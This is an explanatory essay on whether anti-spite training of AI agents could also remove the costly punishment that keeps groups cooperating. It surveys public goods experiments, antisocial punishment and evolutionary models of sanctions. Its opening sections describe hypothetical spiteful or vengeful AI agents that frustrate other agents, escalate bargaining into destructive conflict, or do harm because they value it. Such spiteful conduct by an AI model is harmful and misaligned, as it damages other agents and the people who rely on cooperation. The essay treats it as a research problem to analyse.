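# Could training AI agents against spite also remove the punishment that sustains cooperation?

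## What is the worry, and what do spite and norm-enforcing punishment mean?

Some researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI want to train AI systems to have no wish to harm others for its own sake. Research on human cooperation gives a reason for caution. In many experiments, people spend their own money to make a cheat worse off, with nothing to gain from it, and a number of economists and biologists think that groups cooperate partly because some members will do this. If the willingness to punish cheats comes from the same source as the wish to do harm, training that removes one could remove the other. AI agents and their groups would then be easy to exploit.

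Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed training AI agents against spite in a September 2023 paper, *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with AI systems that might cause suffering on a vast scale. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what other agents want.

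Macé and colleagues worry mainly about conflict between AI systems. Two systems bargaining over resources may end up in a destructive fight because neither knows how far the other will go, and each weighs the risk of a fight against the chance of a better deal. Spite makes fighting more attractive. Suppose an agent counts every unit its rival loses as half a unit gained for itself. It then counts a fight that destroys ten units on each side as a loss of five, where a purely selfish agent would count a loss of ten. Winning is also worth more to it, since the loser's smaller share counts as a gain. They add that spite could keep AIs that share human values from forming alliances against those that do not, and that a spiteful AI might do harm simply because it values harm.

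They single out spite because agents tend to protect their own preferences. A preference formed in training may last when other features of an agent's behavior do not, so preventing a spiteful one could help even if developers fail to give the system the goals they intended. The remedies they suggest are changes to training data and rewards, such as not scoring agents on how far they beat one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also points out that when developers select systems on relative performance, one agent's loss becomes another's gain. "Anti-spite training" here means any change to a system's data, environments or rewards meant to make it less spiteful.

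In their proposal, Macé and colleagues write, "We want agents to sometimes punish other agents for uncooperative behavior," and they concede that telling justified punishment from spiteful punishment will take clearer concepts and better tests than now exist. They also say the plan could backfire by making agents exploitable, though they expect this effect to be fairly small. Work on the plan has continued, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a shift from measuring dangerous traits to steering how they emerge, with more emphasis than before on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

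### The public goods game

Most of the evidence on punishment and cooperation comes from public goods games, experiments in which each member of a group can keep money or put it in a common pot. The pot grows, and the members share it equally. Contributions increase the group's total earnings, but each member earns more by keeping their own money.

Let four players, A, B, C and D, receive 20 tokens each. They decide at the same time how many tokens to put in the pot, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. In the notation of Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, where g is a player's contribution, player i earns

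20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to that player and 1.6 in total to the group, so the player loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6. A player who cares only about money should therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others do, and four such players will each earn less than if they had all contributed.

| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
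|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| None | – | 20 | 80 |

A free rider is a member who contributes little or nothing and still shares the common benefit. When D free rides on three full contributors, D earns 44 tokens, 12 more than under full cooperation, and the other three earn 24 each, 8 fewer.

Many experiments add a second stage, in which players see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Paying to reduce someone else's payoff is called costly punishment, whatever the reason for it. When group members do it themselves, researchers call it peer punishment. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used the numbers above and let each player spend up to ten tokens against each of the others. Every token spent cost the target three, a punishment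 ratio of 3 to 1.

With this ratio, fines must take more than 12 tokens from D before free riding stops paying, so the contributors must spend a total of at least five. Suppose A pays all five. D drops from 44 to 29, below the 32 that D would have earned by contributing. A drops from 24 to 19, which is less than A would have had if nobody had put anything in the pot. B and C keep their 24. They are second-order free riders: they contribute to the common good but leave the cost of punishing to others. If the four never meet again, A gains nothing by spending the five tokens. As Fehr and Gächter point out, a player who cares only about money will therefore never punish in a single encounter, and a free rider who knows that the others are like this can expect no punishment.

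### Five terms, and one example of each

The first terms depend on why A pays. The proposal defines spite as an intrinsic motivation, under at least some conditions, to frustrate the preferences of others. "Intrinsic" means that the frustration is itself the aim, not a means to something else. In its plainest form, spite does not depend on anything the target did. For example, A pays one token to take three from B, who contributed everything, because A prefers B to have less. A loses a token but gains two relative to B, so a training scheme that scored A on its lead over B would reward the choice.

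A retributive motive is an intrinsic wish to see wrongdoers harmed, apart from any effect on future behavior. A has this motive if A would pay five tokens to take fifteen from D after the last round, with nobody watching and no prospect of meeting D again, because A thinks D deserves it.

Instrumental punishment is punishment that someone chooses only for its expected effects, such as deterrence. Suppose the same four people play ten rounds. In round one, A pays five tokens to punish D because A expects D to contribute from then on. If D does, A earns 32 tokens instead of 24 in each of the nine later rounds, a total gain of 72 tokens for the five spent. In round ten, A would pay nothing to punish a free rider because no later rounds remain.

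Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024) defines what an AI system wants without relying on inner feelings. On this definition, a system has a preference for a consequence if, across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, it chooses actions that it believes will make that consequence more likely. By this standard, a spiteful agent keeps frustrating others in many settings, even when this achieves nothing else, while an instrumental punisher stops once it no longer expects punishment to have further effects.

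Altruistic punishment is costly punishment of a norm violator that benefits others and brings the punisher no material gain. The term describes the punishment's effects, whatever the motive. Suppose the experimenters reshuffle the groups after every round, so that A and D never meet twice. If A pays five tokens to fine D, and D responds by contributing 20 in the next group, three strangers there each earn 8 tokens more than they otherwise would. Elster (2005), in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, describes this pattern, in which one person bears the cost and a later partner of the offender benefits. The example with ten rounds and a fixed group does not meet the definition, because A can expect to profit.

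Antisocial punishment is costly punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. For example, someone fines D in round one, and in round two D spends tokens to fine A, who contributed everything. Players can't see who fined them, but Herrmann and colleagues note that high contributors are the most likely to have done it, so a free rider who wants revenge can guess whom to fine. The definition depends only on how the two contributions compare, so a full contributor who fines another full contributor also punishes antisocially, as does a free rider who fines another free rider.

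### Where the definitions overlap

Some of these terms concern the punisher's reasons, one concerns who benefits, and one concerns what the target gave, so a single payment to punish someone can fall under several of them. A common case that is hard to classify is someone who punishes a free rider out of anger.

Fehr and Gächter begin with an example from the American fuel shortage of 1979. Drivers who pushed into the queues at gas stations got into fistfights, and someone shot and killed one of them. An orderly queue is a public good, and the people who attacked queue-jumpers were defending it. Fehr and Gächter think these people were much more likely to be acting out of anger than in the hope of shorter waits on a later visit. They adopt an idea from earlier writers that emotions make threats credible, because it is risky to cheat someone who will retaliate even when doing so is against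 their own interest.

Macé and colleagues count such a person as spiteful. Their examples of spite include retributivism, which means intrinsically valuing harm to those the agent believes have wronged it or broken a norm. They distinguish it only from punishment for instrumental reasons. In a footnote they call it fairly clear that developers should prevent AIs from punishing because they want to harm the transgressor per se. So if A fines D in the reshuffled game because A is angry and wants D to suffer, A is an altruistic punisher judged by the effects and spiteful judged by the motive. Elster, who was not writing about AI, similarly writes that such punishment by the wronged party "is altruistic in its consequences, but motivationally it is closer to revenge."

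The two labels do not contradict each other, but they create a problem for anyone who wants to remove the motive and keep the effects. If "spite" covered only the wish to harm people regardless of what they have done, the proposal would leave A's anger at D alone. But that definition would also exclude vengeance, which is a large part of what the proposal's supporters fear. Taylor also treats vengefulness as a kind of spite, directed at agents that the system believes have wronged or harmed it.

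Taylor also distinguishes punishment by size. "Punitiveness" is a tendency towards disproportionately large punishment, and developers would have to tell it apart from norm enforcement and deterrence, which are desirable. In the game, five tokens spent against D make free riding a losing choice. Ten tokens from A alone would take 30 of D's 44, and ten from each of the three contributors would take more than D has. The size of a punishment is easier to observe than its motive but is no substitute for it, since a vengeful player may fine modestly and a calculating one may fine heavily to deter others.

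Another way out is for an agent to adopt a policy of punishing because the policy deters, and then carry it out even when a particular punishment is no longer worthwhile. Decision theorists call such a policy updateless. D would face the same threat as from an angry A, without anyone in the group having to want D harmed. Macé and colleagues say this might be desirable in principle, but warn that it may be difficult to train.

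Motives are also hard to establish from conduct, even in people. Anger may include a wish to hurt, but a player who fines D could have another motive. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) reports a game in which participants paid to reduce and raise others' incomes although there was no cooperative behavior to reinforce, and inequality strongly influenced how often and how much they did so. In the public goods game, the gap between A and D is 20 tokens, and each token A spends closes it by two, so spending ten leaves both with 14. A player who did this because they disliked inequality would look just like one who wanted D to suffer. The proposal's definition does not settle whether disliking inequality is a form of spite, since the egalitarian wants D to lose tokens, but only until the two players are level.

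Fields define these terms differently, which often causes confusion. Some biologists call an act "punishment" only if the target later cooperates more and the punisher ends up ahead, a definition that Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, trace to work on animals. This definition rules out altruistic punishment because it requires the punisher to benefit. In evolutionary biology, spite is behavior that lowers the lifetime reproductive success of both parties, whatever the actor wants; *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes this from functional or psychological spite. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, classify punishers as "altruistic" or "spiteful" by the concerns they infer behind people's choices, so "altruistic" there refers to an inferred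 motive.

### The argument in premises

With the terms fixed, the worry takes the form of an argument with five premises.

1. Costly punishment sustains cooperation in groups where free riding would otherwise pay.
2. This punishment needs a motive that calculation does not supply, because a calculating member leaves the cost to others and stops when the benefits go to someone else.
3. Anti-spite training would remove that motive.
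4. Others would then exploit the agents that had undergone the training, and the groups that depend on them.
5. Nothing else would fill the gap.

The conclusion that anti-spite training would seriously harm cooperation depends on all five premises. Experiments with people and computer simulations give fairly direct evidence on whether punishment sustains cooperation and why anyone punishes at a loss to themselves. The third premise contains three assumptions: that in people the wish to harm and the readiness to punish free riders are one motive, that AI systems have acquired something like it, and that training cannot remove spite and leave norm-enforcing punishment in place. The last of these is the question of separability. Nobody appears to have trained a model against spite and then measured whether it still punishes free riders, so for AI systems we have to infer the answer from people,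 simulations and the behavior of existing models.

Taylor approaches the question from the other direction, asking under what conditions training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. If the two traits are linked, a developer who changes either one will also change the other. Evidence that training can change one without the other would be some reason, though not a conclusive one, to expect that the reverse is also possible.

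Conditional cooperation, which means contributing as long as others do and withdrawing when they do not, might fill the gap without any punishment stage. But it also hurts members who cooperated. If A responds to D's free riding by giving nothing in the next round, D's earnings fall from 44 to 36, but those of B and C, who did nothing wrong, fall from 24 to 16, less than they would have had with no pot at all. A fine targets only D. Pool punishment, in which members fund or report to an institution that does the punishing, is just as precise and doesn't depend on any individual being angry enough to pay to punish. However, someone must set up the institution, and its members must keep paying for it.

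## Does costly punishment sustain cooperation?

The worry about anti-spite training rests on the claim that costly punishment sustains cooperation where people would otherwise gain by free riding. Economists have tested this claim for decades, often by having the same people play a public goods game with and without a punishment stage. Punishment usually raises contributions in these games, but it is much less clear whether it leaves the players better off.

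### The founding experiments

Fehr and Gächter ran their experiment in early 1996 with 112 students, in groups of four and with the payoffs set out above. Everyone played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without, and some played the punishment rounds first. Forty students kept the same three partners throughout. The other 72 played in sessions of 24, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round. A player who fined a free rider had about a 13 percent chance of sharing a group with that person in the next round, and neither would have known it.

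| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero. In the last round, 53 percent of players in fixed groups and 75 percent of those in reshuffled groups kept all their tokens. With punishment, the fixed groups came close to full cooperation, and 82.5 percent of their members contributed all 20 tokens in the last round. Contributions in the reshuffled groups stayed at around 12 tokens on average, but members never settled on a common amount, and their last-round contributions ranged from 0 to 20 tokens.

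The players also responded to the possibility of punishment alone. When the ten rounds without punishment came first, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had been fined. Free riders evidently expected fines and contributed more in advance.

The fines went mostly to low contributors. Players in this experiment fined each other by assigning points, each of which took away a tenth of what the target had earned from the pot and from tokens kept. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 points, losing about two thirds of their earnings. People who gave more than the others' average received few points, however far above it they were. Low contributors who were fined usually gave more in the next round. They did so 89 percent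 of the time in the fixed groups, by an average of 4.6 tokens, and 78 percent of the time in the reshuffled groups, by an average of 3.8 tokens.

Whatever people felt about free riders, this scheme encouraged fining them, because each point took a tenth of the target's earnings. A free rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens and loses 4.4 per point, while each contributor earns 24 and loses only 2.4. Most later experiments used a fixed punishment ratio instead.

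In the reshuffled sessions, two players who met in an early round were still likely to meet again before the tenth, so some might have punished in the hope of profiting later. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions in which no two people met twice, and told the players so. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the reshuffled groups. High contributors still did the great majority of the punishing, and they kept doing it in the last round. *Altruistic punishment in humans*, their 2002 article in *Nature*, reports a larger experiment in which no two people met twice. Punishment again raised contributions, and above-average contributors mostly fined below-average ones. These fines count as altruistic punishment because the punishers could not profit from meeting the people they fined again.

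Punishers in the 1996 experiment ran little risk of retaliation. Players learned how much they had lost to fines but not who had fined them, and the screen listed contributions in a new order each round, so nobody could track a particular partner between rounds.

### What punishment costs

At a punishment ratio of 3 to 1, each token spent on punishment costs the group four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Each additional token contributed to the pot adds only 0.6 tokens to the group's earnings, so each token spent on punishment must raise contributions by almost seven tokens for the group to break even.

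In the earlier example, A spent five tokens to take 15 from D, so the group lost 20. If D then contributed everything, the group would earn 128 tokens a round instead of 116 and make up the loss within two rounds. If D kept free riding, the group would not recover its loss. Whether punishment benefits the group depends on how readily free riders start contributing when punished, how many rounds remain, and how soon the threat alone deters free riding.

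In the first round of the 1996 experiment, groups with a punishment stage earned about 40 percent less than they did without one, because people paid for many fines while contributions were still low. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from round four, but reshuffled groups did not until round nine. By the last round, punishment raised earnings by roughly 20 percent in fixed groups and 10 percent in reshuffled ones.

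Punishment should be more beneficial in a longer game, and Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this in 2008 by comparing games of ten and fifty rounds. In the fifty-round games, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not. They kept contributions high and seldom needed to fine anyone after the early rounds, so they ended up spending very little on punishment.

The punishment ratio also affects this arithmetic. At 3 to 1, A's five tokens were enough to leave D worse off free riding than contributing. At 1 to 1, the contributors would have to spend 13 tokens between them to do the same, and the group would lose 26. *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (Egas and Riedl, 2008) reports an internet experiment that varied the cost and impact of punishment, with a participant pool much broader than the usual students. Cooperation held up only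 where punishment cost the punisher little and took a lot from the target. Even there, the fines destroyed more than the additional contributions produced.

### When targets can strike back

*Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) tested punishment in a repeated two-player game. The study paired 104 Boston-area students at random, and after each round a pair had a three-in-four chance of playing another round together. Players could cooperate, paying one unit so that the other received two (or three, in a second version), or defect, gaining one unit while the other lost one. In half of the sessions, they could also punish, paying one unit so that the other lost four.

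The option to punish raised the share of cooperative choices from 21 to 52 percent in the first version and from 43 to 60 percent in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly in either version. The players who punished most earned least, and in the first version the five highest earners never punished. Successful players answered a defection by defecting, and cooperation sometimes recovered. Some players instead punished the defector, who punished them back, and both finished near the bottom of the ranking.

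Two features of the game limit how far this result counts against punishment. First, punishing replaced a player's ordinary move, so its real cost was the payoff the player gave up by not defecting. Against a defector, defecting earned nothing and punishing lost two units, while the punishment left the defector three units worse off. The real ratio of the defector's loss to the punisher's was therefore 3 to 2, much less favorable than the nominal 4 to 1. Second, the game had only two players, so refusing to cooperate hurt only the defector. In a group of four, it would also hurt the other contributors, as the earlier example of conditional cooperation showed.

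Nikiforakis (2008) let players in a public goods game retaliate by paying to fine those who had fined them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than they did with no punishment at all. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) point out that most everyday situations allow one punishment to follow another, unlike the founding experiments, which used a single anonymous round of fines.

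### Sixteen cities

Players can take revenge in the next round even without a special stage for it. Herrmann and colleagues showed how much damage this and other antisocial punishment can do. They ran the same experiment in sixteen cities with 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and broadly middle-class backgrounds. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each point spent on punishment took three from the target. The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment.

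| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
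| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Punishment raised contributions in eleven of the sixteen cities, though the evidence is statistically weak in some of them. In the other five the change was not significant, and in Riyadh, Athens and Muscat average contributions were slightly lower with punishment. Earlier experiments of the same design in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase, which made the effect look general, but those are the regions where Herrmann and colleagues found little antisocial punishment.

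Cities differed only modestly in how heavily players fined free riders. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens fining each group member who had contributed at least 11 tokens fewer than they had. If three contributors each spent that much fining D, D would lose about 25 tokens, twice what D had gained by free riding. Cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, the fining of players who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. In some cities, players fined them as harshly as they fined free riders.

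Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions in the punishment game (rank correlation −0.90). One likely explanation is that low contributors who expect to be fined either way have little reason to give more. Consistent with this, fines improved low contributors' behavior least in the cities with the most antisocial punishment. Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment, since players who received more fines in one round fined high contributors more in the next.

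The correlation overstates the effect of antisocial punishment itself. In cities with a lot of it, participants also contributed less in the first round, before anyone had been fined. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compared groups that started at the same level of contributions. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment still went with 2.2 fewer tokens contributed over the following rounds, or 1.3 fewer when they compared groups within the same city. Punishment of free riders went with higher contributions, by about half a token per point. The experiment did not set the amount of punishment, so these are only associations, and groups that cooperated badly for other reasons may also have punished badly.

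Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where more people considered tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging justifiable. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal punishment and formal law enforcement complement each other, so peer punishment works best where courts and police are already effective. This casts doubt on a common view that private punishment fills the gap left by weak institutions.

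### Fourteen features at once

By this point, experiments had shown that many factors matter, including the length of the game, the punishment ratio, the chance of retaliation and the population. Each study typically varied only one or two of them, so nobody could say how much each mattered relative to the others. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) set out to compare them directly in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. The study, published in *Science* in April 2026, is the best current evidence on when punishment helps. Rand also co-wrote *Winners don't punish*.

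The researchers described a public goods game by fourteen features, including group size (2 to 20 players), length (1 to 30 rounds), the return on contributions, and whether players could chat, see one another's earnings, or reward one another. They sampled 360 versions of the game, in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was available, and recruited 7,100 people online to play them. In the first wave, they ran 320 versions once each to look for patterns. In the second, they ran 40 new versions, chosen at random and registered in advance, with eight to twelve groups in each.

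Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of players' tokens in the first wave and from 74 to 82 percent in the second, but it lowered average earnings. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes anything and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything and nobody pays for a fine or a reward, earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second. The second drop was at the edge of statistical significance.

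The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, where the estimates are more reliable, punishment lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst version, a 44 percent loss, and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best, a 29 percent gain. In the first wave, where the researchers had to group similar versions together, the effect ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain. Chance alone would not produce differences this large.

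Alsobay and colleagues then trained statistical models on the first wave to forecast what groups in the second would earn with punishment, given the features of the game and what groups earned without it. The best model accounted for about half of the variation. They also asked 53 academics, six of whom had published on public goods games, and 500 laypeople to make the same forecasts. Although a great deal of research had identified which features matter, the average forecast of either group was barely better than guessing the first-wave mean every time, and none of the 553 people beat the model.

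To find out which features the forecasts depended on, they scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the model became.

- Communication mattered most by a wide margin. Scrambling it raised the error by 60 percent, and punishment worked consistently better where players could chat.
- The starting position of the tokens came next, at 18 percent. If the tokens began in the pot and players had to take them out, punishment worked better when players could withdraw any amount, and worse when they had to choose between all and nothing.
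- The length of the game raised the error by 11.5 percent. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate, and less so if they could see one another's earnings.
- The option to reward others helped consistently but counted for less, at 4.6 percent.

The punishment ratio, which Egas and Riedl had found decisive, made almost no difference to the forecasts. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the technology of punishment, but they also allow that their model may have fitted noise in the first-wave data. Their result on game length does not contradict the benefits that Gächter, Renner and Sefton found in long games, since those games ran for fifty rounds and Alsobay and colleagues' games ran for at most thirty.

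The figure for communication may also partly reflect its benefit to cooperation in general, since talking helps people cooperate even when nobody can punish. The model took into account what each kind of group earned without punishment, which should remove much of that general benefit, but in the first wave it had only one game from which to estimate this. Still, communication should help punishment in particular, because players who can talk can agree on what counts as free riding, share the cost of fining and avoid fining the same person several times over. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025), groups of ten students played ten rounds, exchanged messages and could punish defection, and a punishment worked better the more players joined in. Each group either passed written advice to the next or sent some of its members on to it. Over successive groups, players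 came to coordinate their punishment.

High contributions without punishment also help explain why punishment so often lost money here. Players contributed 73 percent of their tokens even when nobody could punish, about twice the share in the fixed groups of 1996. Many could talk to one another or started with their tokens already in the pot. When a group mostly cooperates anyway, punishment has less free riding to prevent, but each fine costs just as much.

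Alsobay and colleagues drew their participants from two online platforms, so their results don't show how societies differ. Otto (2026), reviewing cross-national experiments, writes that cultural background explains most of the variation in how people cooperate. Those experiments varied the population but not the game, whereas Alsobay and colleagues did the reverse. They describe varying both together as largely unexplored. A version of the game that works well with online participants might fail with a population that takes revenge on contributors.

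### Outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that laboratory punishment may have little to do with how people sustain cooperation elsewhere. In his view, the experiments show that people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them the means, but not that costly punishment keeps real groups together without such help. He found that groups in the anthropological and historical record mostly used gossip, ridicule, exclusion and collectively organized sanctions, which require little sacrifice from any one person. The cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard had made a related argument in 2010, that people in small societies tend to deal with cheats by avoiding them and finding better partners.

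The design of the experiments supports the objection. A separate stage where punishing is the only available action may prompt people to punish, because participants often try to do what they think the experimenter wants. Dreber and colleagues gave their players several options in every round partly to reduce this pressure, and only 6 to 8 percent of choices were punishments. Most experiments are also anonymous, which protects punishers from the people they fine.

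The examples that Fehr and Gächter took from ordinary life are mixed evidence for costly punishment. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities boycotted the shops and cinemas of people who supported the strikebreakers' union and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. Fehr and Gächter thought that similar forces were at work in their experiment. But the whole village shared the burden of ostracism, so no one had to bear it alone, as Guala's account predicts. The drivers who attacked queue-jumpers in 1979 are closer to the lone punishers in the laboratory, and the violence in those queues shows how harmful such punishment can be.

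Defenders of the laboratory work have replied with field experiments, in which researchers stage a breach of a norm in public and watch what strangers do. Some strangers do confront the violator, at some risk and with nothing to gain. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) compared small and large violations. Strangers were no more likely to punish the larger ones, either by confronting the violator or by refusing to help, though they worried more about retaliation. In the 1996 laboratory experiment, by contrast, fines grew steadily with the shortfall. Evolutionary models of cooperation rely on that pattern, because people have little reason to avoid a larger offense if the punishment is no greater than for a smaller one.

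The field evidence shows that unaided punishment does happen, but it gives no reason to think that such punishment is the main way groups sustain cooperation. Almaatouq, who co-wrote the fourteen-feature study, similarly warns of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings" in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). Guala's objection is also narrower than it may look, because ostracism and collective sanctions still require members who are willing to help make someone worse off. A group whose members all refused would have neither fines nor boycotts.

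The first premise of the argument therefore holds more securely for contributions than for welfare. The threat of fines can keep people contributing when cooperation would otherwise collapse, if the fines fall on free riders and punishers do not fear revenge. Groups that can talk and stay together for a long time have the most to lose if their members stop punishing. Where members often fine contributors, as in Muscat or Athens, the option to punish does not raise contributions, so nothing offsets its cost, and training that removed only these antisocial fines would help.

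## Why would anyone pay to punish free riders?

In the reshuffled groups of the 1996 experiment, players spent money to fine people they were unlikely to meet again. The argument's second premise is that people need a motive other than calculated self-interest to make such payments. Economists and biologists have looked for other explanations, because relying on punishment to stop free riding seems to create a new free-rider problem, in which members leave the punishing to others.

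### The second-order free-rider problem

In the four-player game, D gains 12 tokens by free riding on three full contributors, earning 44 instead of 32. Suppose A, B and C each spend two tokens to fine D, and each token spent takes three from D. D loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If C keeps its two tokens, the fine falls to 12 and D earns the same 32 as it would have by contributing. C earns 24 in that round, while A and B earn 22 each.

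| Contributors who each spend two tokens | Fine | D earns | Each punisher earns | Each other contributor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 18 | 26 | 22 | – |
| Two | 12 | 32 | 22 | 24 |
| One | 6 | 38 | 22 | 24 |
| None | 0 | 44 | – | 24 |

A and B can reason just as C did. If all three do, nobody pays and D keeps 44 tokens.

*Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (Oliver, 1980) treats punishing a free rider as a public good, since everyone gains from D's later contributions whether or not they paid for the fine. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi likewise treated a system of sanctions as a public good in a 1986 study. Oliver argued that paying to make others contribute can be rational even when contributing is not, because the two decisions have different costs and benefits. Some theorists had concluded the opposite. In the example, contributing costs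 A a net 12 tokens every round. Fining D costs A five tokens once, even if A pays alone, and can bring A eight tokens in every later round, so a selfish A could sensibly refuse to contribute and still pay for the fine.

Biologists ask instead which behavior spreads when people copy those who earn more, or when high earners leave more offspring. Suppose everyone in a large population starts out contributing and fining free riders, but occasionally someone fails to contribute by accident. At first, a free rider earns 26 tokens, less than the 32 people earn in groups where everyone contributes, so free riding doesn't spread. But each time someone fails to contribute, the contributors who fine them earn 22, while any contributor who doesn't fine them earns 24, so people gradually stop fining. Once only one contributor in each group still fines, a free rider earns 38, and people start copying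 free riders. Eventually everyone keeps their tokens and earns 20.

Panchanathan and Boyd's *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004) describes this sequence as the standard result in models of costly punishment. Some private gain for the punisher is not enough by itself to prevent it. Henrich and Boyd's 2001 paper on why people punish defectors cites a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which punishment that benefits the punisher spreads at first but never becomes more than modestly common.

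Punishment can still decline when the accidents are removed. If nobody ever free rides, people who would punish and people who would not each earn 32 tokens, so nothing keeps up the number of punishers. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014) point out in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* that the share of punishers can drift down by chance until free riders can return without much risk.

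### Punishing those who do not punish

Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper also contains the best-known solution, which is to punish members who fail to punish. If C saves two tokens by not helping to fine D, A can spend one token to fine C three, so C would do better to help.

Someone must still pay for the fine on C, and a fourth member could leave that to A. Boyd and Richerson end this regress with a single rule: punish anyone who breaks the rule, including anyone who fails to punish when it requires them to. When nearly everyone follows the rule, members lose more by breaking it than by following it. But this holds whatever the rule requires, so members could enforce a useless or harmful custom just as firmly, which is why the paper's title refers to the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)".

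The rule also requires a lot of information, because A has to know that C could have fined D and chose not to. Sasaki and colleagues note that each further step makes this information harder to get, because someone who neglects only the last duty in the chain looks almost the same as someone who performs them all.

*The evolution of punishing institutions* (Salahshour, 2020) simulates contributors to a common pot who can also pay into a punishment fund. The simulations varied how the fund divided its fines between free riders and contributors who had not paid into it. Punishment survived only if the fund fined both groups. But free riders could also set up a fund to fine contributors, and when the common pot returned little, these free riders took over the population.

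### Selection between groups

Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson proposed in 2003 that competition between groups could preserve punishment even among people who never meet twice. Their argument depends on a difference between what people give up by contributing and what they give up by punishing.

In the four-player game, a free rider earns 20 tokens more than a contributor in the same group, however many others contribute. The free rider earns 44 tokens and the contributor 24 when three people contribute, and 28 and 8 when one does. Punishers earn two tokens less than other contributors, but only when there is someone to punish. If free riding occurs in one round out of twenty, they earn an average of only a tenth of a token less per round. Oliver had already noted that punishments cost less as cooperation spreads, because they go to people who don't cooperate, while rewards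 cost more, because they go to people who do.

Groups with many punishers keep contributing and do better than groups without them. They may win conflicts, or their neighbors may copy their customs. This advantage would have to be very large to offset a loss of 20 tokens per round, but a modest one can offset a loss of a tenth. In the model, people can therefore become punishers even though punishing never benefits them personally. The model assumes that groups differ and stay different long enough to compete. Heavy migration would mix punishers and non-punishers in every group and remove the advantage.

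Other models also let cooperators escape from free riders. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) combines competition between groups with a choice to stay out of the common project, which limits what free riders can take. Where people interact only with neighbors, contributors can form clusters and mostly benefit one another. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) simulates players on a grid, some of whom contribute and fine free riders while others free ride and fine contributors. Under some combinations of fines and costs, the contributors who punished took over the whole grid, even when contributors would have died out with clustering alone. When the players mixed freely and the pot multiplied contributions by less than the size of the group, all contributors died out.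 The four-player game also has a multiplier below its group size, at 1.6.

### Reputation

Competition between groups can preserve punishers even though they earn less than the other contributors in their own group. Panchanathan and Boyd looked instead for a form of punishment that lets the punisher save resources. In their model, members of a group first choose whether to contribute to a common project. Then, in each of a series of periods, a randomly chosen member needs help, and each helper gives up less than the person in need gains from that help. All members know how the others have acted.

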